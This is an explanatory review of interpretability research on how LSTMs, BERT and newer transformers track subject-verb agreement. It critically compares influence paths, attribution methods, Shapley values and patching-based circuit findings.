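The full-model figures for SP and PS in nounPP are about 13 and 12 points lower than those Lakretz and colleagues reported for the same network and sets. The 2020 paper doesn't explain the gap, so comparisons within this table are safer than comparisons with Lakretz's results.

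Without the subject's path, the model partly follows the second noun instead. It does well when that noun matches the subject in number and much worse than chance when it doesn't, so average accuracy falls to about chance.

This is good evidence that agreement depends on the subject's candidate values. It is weaker evidence about the primary path itself, because fixing these values also blocks every other route through either of them. In nounPP, that comes to 2,152 of the 6,946 routes, counted as before.

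On its own, the path gets 70% of verbs right in nounPP and 69% in nounPPAdv, compared with 87% and 96% for the full model and 50% for guessing. It therefore recovers about half of the model's advantage over guessing in nounPP and about two fifths in nounPPAdv. Lu and colleagues interpret the test as showing that primary paths account for "most" of the model's handling of subject number, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The missing accuracy could come from the other paths, or from gates that normally adjust to each sentence but are held at their averages in this test.

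Cutting the second noun's path gives the best result, raising accuracy to 93% and 99%. Nearly all of the gain is in sentences with attractors (from 74% to 94% in SP, for example). This is the strongest support for the competition account, since the model must still be able to use the subject's number once the attractor's main path is cut.

In the last column, where both nouns' paths are cut, the model chooses the singular verb in 61% to 70% of sentences in every condition, whether the subject is singular or plural. This is consistent with Jumelet's singular default and is evidence against the plural default that the 2020 paper proposes.

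### A rule or a shortcut?

In their 2020 paper, Lu and colleagues asked whether the LSTM handles agreement through statistical heuristics or through "generalized knowledge", as a system with explicit grammar rules would. They conclude that it uses generalized knowledge, because one path dominates in all the contexts they tried and attractors don't weaken that path.

In all of these sentences the subject is the first noun, so a network that simply stored the first noun's number would choose the right verb every time, possibly through this same path. A stable path therefore doesn't show that the LSTM identifies the subject grammatically. Lakretz and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that LSTMs rely partly on this shortcut. Lu and colleagues note that their sentences are short, and they expect the primary path to fade as the distance between subject and verb grows, until the model's handling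 of number becomes "mostly heuristic-like". In their results, the path's share already falls from 47% to 7% for singular subjects and from 33% to 3% for plural ones.

Hao's (2020) independent study of the same network, *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, covers more kinds of sentence. Hao started from the difference between the two verb scores and worked backwards, dividing each value's score among the terms that were added to produce that value. If a memory value of 0.9 is the sum of 0.6 from the old memory and 0.3 from the new word, two thirds of its score goes to the old memory. The gates get no score of their own, whereas many paths in Lu's method run through them.

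Some of Hao's sentences put another noun before the subject, as in "the mechanic said the manager laughs". The model got 96% of these right, so it doesn't just match the verb to the first noun. Across ten sentence types, the model was more accurate on those where the subject more often had the highest score of any word (a correlation of 0.65). When it chose the wrong verb, the two nouns' scores tended to be close, which again looks like competition between the nouns. Hao concludes that the model does match verbs with their subjects.

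Hao's results also show signs of shortcuts. Capitalizing the first "the" raised accuracy from 65% to 84% on sentences like "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs". Hao attributes this to the fact that "The" nearly always starts a sentence, so it hints at which noun is the subject. In "the farmers smile and swim", the model seems to take the number of "swim" largely from "smile", which gives the right answer without requiring it to find the subject.

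The model failed most clearly on sentences such as "the officers that the parents hate laugh". It got only 69% of them right, and 57% without "that". The subject had the highest score in no more than a fifth of them, and Hao thinks the second noun probably determines the verb. The model was right on 81% of sentences such as "the senator knows many different foreign languages and is", where the subject is much further from the verb, and on 95% once Hao set aside those with the ambiguous word "like". The first verb also helps in these sentences, so distance isn't the only difference, but the results suggest that nesting is harder for this network than distance. Lu and colleagues expected longer contexts to cause problems, and did not test sentences with nested clauses.

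## From the LSTM to transformers

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer such as BERT processes all the words of a sentence at once and carries information up through a stack of layers. Each word has a representation in every layer, starting with its embedding. Attention heads move information between words by adding a weighted mix of the other words' representations to each word's own. A skip connection copies each word's representation to the next layer, bypassing the heads. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each word's representation separately.

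BERT fills in a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For the agreement test, a researcher hides the verb in "the author next to the guards is young" and compares BERT's scores for "is" and "are".

### Searching for a route

To study agreement, Lu and colleagues used a small BERT with six layers and eight heads per layer. Even this model has far too many paths to list. In a ten-word sentence, each representation draws on ten representations in the layer below, so there are 10⁶ paths back through the six layers from the hidden verb. If we also distinguish the heads, each representation has 8 × 10 links through heads and one through its skip connection. That gives 81⁶ paths, or about 280 billion, compared with 41,561 for the LSTM in its longest sentences.

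Lu and colleagues therefore work with influence patterns. A pattern is a sequence of nodes, and it stands for all the paths that pass through those nodes in that order, whatever they do in between. For a pattern π with nodes π₁, π₂ and so on, the influence is

I(π) = E_{z∼D} [ Π ∂π_{i+1}/∂π_i ]

where D is again the interpolation line. The derivative between two nodes already includes every route between them, by the chain rule. One product is therefore enough, however many paths the pattern covers.

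The search for a strong pattern is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back:

1. Start with only the source (such as "author") and the target (the score of "is" minus the score of "are"). This pattern covers every path between them.
2. Try each word position in the first layer as an extra node, and keep the one that leaves the pattern with the most influence.
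3. Do the same in each later layer, up to the hidden verb's position in the last one. The result is a word-level pattern.
4. Between each pair of neighboring nodes, choose the attention head or skip connection with the most influence. This gives a head-level pattern, which is a single path.

For ten words, the search tries about a hundred options. If a word's total influence favors the wrong verb, the search looks for the route that most favors that verb.

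A greedy search can miss the strongest path. Suppose one node in the first layer carries an influence of 5, spread evenly over five paths, and another carries 4 along a single path. The search picks the first node and ends up with a path whose influence is only 1. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the best result. They compared each of 100 patterns they found with 1,000 random alternatives, and theirs had more influence in practically every case. But nearly all random paths in a graph of this size are weak, so the comparison doesn't rule out a better pattern.

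### What the patterns showed in BERT

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,000 sentences for each of four subject-verb tasks and two reflexive pronoun tasks, one contrasting "himself" with "themselves" and the other "himself" with "herself". They also tested a 12-layer BERT on 220 short sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the head-level patterns, and attention heads made up the rest. In sentences such as "the farmer that the guards love is young", the subject's grammatical number stayed at the subject's position until a head in the last layer moved it to the masked verb. This resembles the LSTM's primary path, which stores the number at the subject and uses it only at the verb. Lu and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone can't describe how information flows through BERT.

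A high share of skip connections is partly to be expected, however, because information has to change position only once to get from the subject to the verb. A path through six layers can therefore use one head and five skip connections (83%). Where the information changes position is more informative, and Lu and colleagues study this mainly with sentences that contain object relative clauses, like the one about the farmer.

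The same sentences suggest that BERT uses some ungrammatical cues. With a singular subject, the influence of "that" took the same route as the subject's, as if "that" were a singular pronoun. With a plural subject, the influence of "that" went through a different head and joined the subject's position before the last layer, which fits its role of marking the start of a clause. "Love" and "hate" also behaved like singular nouns, which they can be in other sentences. When the subject was singular and the attractor plural, this pushed BERT towards the right verb for the wrong reason. BERT got 100% of these sentences right with "love" and 99% with "hate", but only 82% with "like", whose influence was weaker. Lu and colleagues describe these interpretations as speculative because they come from a few examples.

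### Keeping only the patterns

To test whether the patterns are enough for the task, Lu and colleagues kept only the nodes on the patterns of words that favor the correct answer, set all other nodes to zero, and ran the model again. For comparison, they built patterns from the largest attention weights and from conductance, which measures how much of the input's attribution flows through a node. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

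| Task | Full model | Word-level patterns | Attention-based patterns | Conductance patterns | Head-level patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after object relative clause | 96 | 96 | 61 | 93 | 70 |
| Verb after subject relative clause | 100 | 99 | 55 | 91 | 62 |
| Verb inside a complement clause | 100 | 100 | 49 | 88 | 56 |
| Verb after prepositional phrase | 100 | 96 | 63 | 90 | 65 |
| Reflexive, number | 83 | 98 | 56 | 71 | 78 |
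| Reflexive, gender | 73 | 99 | 65 | 95 | 89 |
| Sentiment | 92 | 97 | 47 | 94 | 86 |

The word-level patterns score very well partly because of how they were selected. Lu and colleagues chose them by their positive effect on an answer already known to be correct, so the test removes much of what would lead BERT to a wrong answer. This helps explain why the reduced model beats the full one on reflexive pronouns (98% against 83% for number, and 99% against 73% for gender). An explanation of BERT should also reproduce its mistakes, and these patterns remove many of them. Cutting the second noun's path in the LSTM raised accuracy in much the same way.

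The selection also makes the comparison with attention weights uneven, because those weights don't depend on which answer is correct. Conductance does, so comparing the patterns with it is fairer. On the subject-verb tasks, the word-level patterns scored 3 to 12 percentage points higher than conductance. Lu and colleagues expected conductance to come close, because a pattern with exactly one internal node has the same influence as that node's conductance. The gain therefore comes from choosing the nodes as a connected sequence. The 2018 influence measure from Leino and colleagues scored much lower, at 50% to 71% on the same tasks.

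The head-level patterns get only 56% to 70% of the verbs right, where guessing would give 50%. One path per word is not enough for BERT, just as the primary path was not enough for the LSTM. But the skip connections matter. When Lu and colleagues replaced each skip connection in these patterns with all eight heads of its layer, accuracy fell to between 50% and 58%, even though the model kept more nodes.

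Attention weights still contain some of the same information. On the subject-verb tasks, the head in a pattern had the largest attention weight 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

### Does the subject's position matter?

The LSTM experiments left open whether a network finds the grammatical subject or just uses the first noun. Lu and Datta developed a way to study part of this question in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022). A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the output when one feature is added to a random selection of the others. Lu and Datta give each word two features, its presence and its position, and remove position information by shuffling words. In one version, words with known positions have to stay exactly where they are, while in another they can shift along the sentence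 as long as they keep their order. If a word's position matters much more in the strict version, the model relies on the word's absolute position in the sentence.

They first tried the method on artificial tasks with known explanations, such as detecting whether a sequence of eight symbols begins with the same symbol twice, where only the first two symbols and their positions matter. For transformers, the strict version had a correlation of 0.96 with the true explanation. Integrated gradients, the method behind influence paths, had a correlation of only 0.05 or 0.12, depending on the neutral input used for positions. Its correlations for the symbols alone were 0.55 and 0.52, and they varied widely between runs.

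This is a warning about the group's earlier method from two of its own members, but the figures don't apply directly to the agreement studies. Those studies used a midpoint noun or the marker for a hidden word as the neutral input, while the artificial tasks used zeros for symbols. Lu and Datta suggest that the interpolation line passes through position values that match no real sequence. That would not be a problem when only a noun's number changes.

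They also tested four models on real sentences containing relative clauses with attractors. The strict and looser versions gave very different values for the subject's position in sentences like "the author that likes the guards is young", but not in sentences like "the author that the guards like is young". Lu and Datta then added a single symbol, such as a comma or #, to the start of each sentence, which moves the subject one position later without changing the grammar. The table shows the percentage of correct verbs.

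| Model | Subject clause | Subject clause with symbol | Object clause | Object clause with symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92 | 79 | 91 | 86 |
| BERT-Base | 99 | 94 | 93 | 93 |
| BERT-Large | 96 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| RoBERTa | 72 | 64 | 71 | 71 |

Every model did worse across subject clauses, where the attractor stands right before the verb. (One passage of the paper swaps the two clause types, but the table matches the paper's conclusion.) The models seem to use the subject's absolute position as a cue when a nearby noun is distracting, but it can't be their only cue, since most of their answers stayed correct.

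### Gradients in current circuit research

Researchers now often look for agreement circuits with activation patching. They run a model on "the keys to the cabinet" but replace one component's value with its value from "the key to the cabinet". If the model then gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that component carries the subject's number. To save runs, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient. An attribution is a similar product, but it uses the average gradient along a line, while attribution patching uses the gradient at one point.

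In deep networks such gradients can be very unreliable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposed relevance patching, which holds some of the network's nonlinear parts constant while computing the gradient. For example, one common activation function multiplies its input x by a gate that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. At x = 1, the gate is 0.84, and so is the output. The gradient is 1.08, so multiplying it by the input gives more than the output. With the gate held at 0.84, the product equals the output. Integrated gradients also give 0.84 here, but they need gradients at many points between 0 and 1.

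Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their estimates with actual activation patching on a task where the model must identify who receives an object. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with relevance patching. The gains were smaller for attention heads, and the correlation reached only 0.622 for the feed-forward layers of the larger Qwen2-7B. On subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful to the full model as those found by integrated gradients, without the ten interpolation steps that integrated gradients used.

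Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used relevance patching to find candidate neurons in Pythia-1B, and then intervened on them. They measured the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48. Their final circuit has 18 neurons, all in the feed-forward networks, and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words.
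- One head in layer 13 moves the number to the last word before the verb.
- Eight neurons at that word, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the verb scores. Three favor the correct form, and five work against it.

When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's values with averages, the gap fell 78%, to 0.76. When they swapped in values from the same sentence with the other subject number, the gap went to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 produced by changing the subject's number in the sentence itself. The circuit therefore carries most, but not all, of the agreement signal. It is also partly hand-built, since the researchers added some candidates themselves and pruned the set step by step.

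The circuit also worked in other kinds of sentence, including "At the office, the guard near the doctors...", where another noun comes before the subject. Swapping the circuit's values still moved the gap 85% of the way, so Pythia-1B doesn't simply match the verb to the first noun. The circuit failed when an adverb came right before the verb ("the guard near the doctors often..."), and the figure fell to 42%. The last eight neurons may work only right after a noun.

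Yao and colleagues also examined copies of the model saved during training. Pythia-1B reached 99.0% accuracy on agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, but its circuit kept changing. The number of neurons at the subject needed for half of the effect fell from about 555 to about 31, though not steadily. Two heads in layer 15 did most of the transport at first, before the head in layer 13 took over. Ten training runs of a smaller model mostly showed the same concentration in fewer neurons, and the three most important heads changed in every run. The circuit found in a finished model may therefore differ from the one it used when it first learned the task.

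Like the work on influence paths, this work starts from the difference between two verb scores, uses gradients to narrow the search, and finds a small set of units that carry number from the subject to the verb. It also supports the BERT result that number mostly stays at the subject's position until a late head moves it. Averaging out the heads' contribution from the subject to itself lowered the gap between the verb scores only from 3.48 to 3.43. But the ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal, so the skip connections don't just carry an unchanged copy. Lu and colleagues could not see this in BERT because their graphs have no separate nodes for feed-forward neurons. By the end of training, the head in layer 13 also took some of the number information from the preposition, so not all of it stays at the subject.

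The main advance is that Yao and colleagues intervene by swapping values between real sentences at a chosen word, which avoids both the zeros used in the BERT test and the artificial midpoint noun used in the LSTM study. Neither their paper nor the relevance patching paper cites Lu or Datta, so the similarities don't show that these methods grew out of influence paths, though both papers use integrated gradients for comparison.

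Other models have similar heads. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found one in Gemma 2B that represents the subject's number along a single direction, in both English and Spanish. Adding or subtracting the direction found in English flipped the number of the model's Spanish verbs. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, applied activation patching to 29 languages and found that languages whose verbs change with the subject partly share the heads responsible for agreement.

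Datta and Lofred Madzou commented on this line of research in an undated article for TruEra, apparently from 2023. The article is mainly about influence functions, a different method from influence paths, which trace a model's output to its training examples. Datta and Madzou cite the BERT study as a sign of progress on smaller models and write that its patterns account for "far more model performance" than attention-based and layer-based methods. That claim is generous, since conductance came close to matching them on the subject-verb tasks. They call mechanistic interpretability of large language models, the study of the models' internal workings, "a worthwhile direction for further research".
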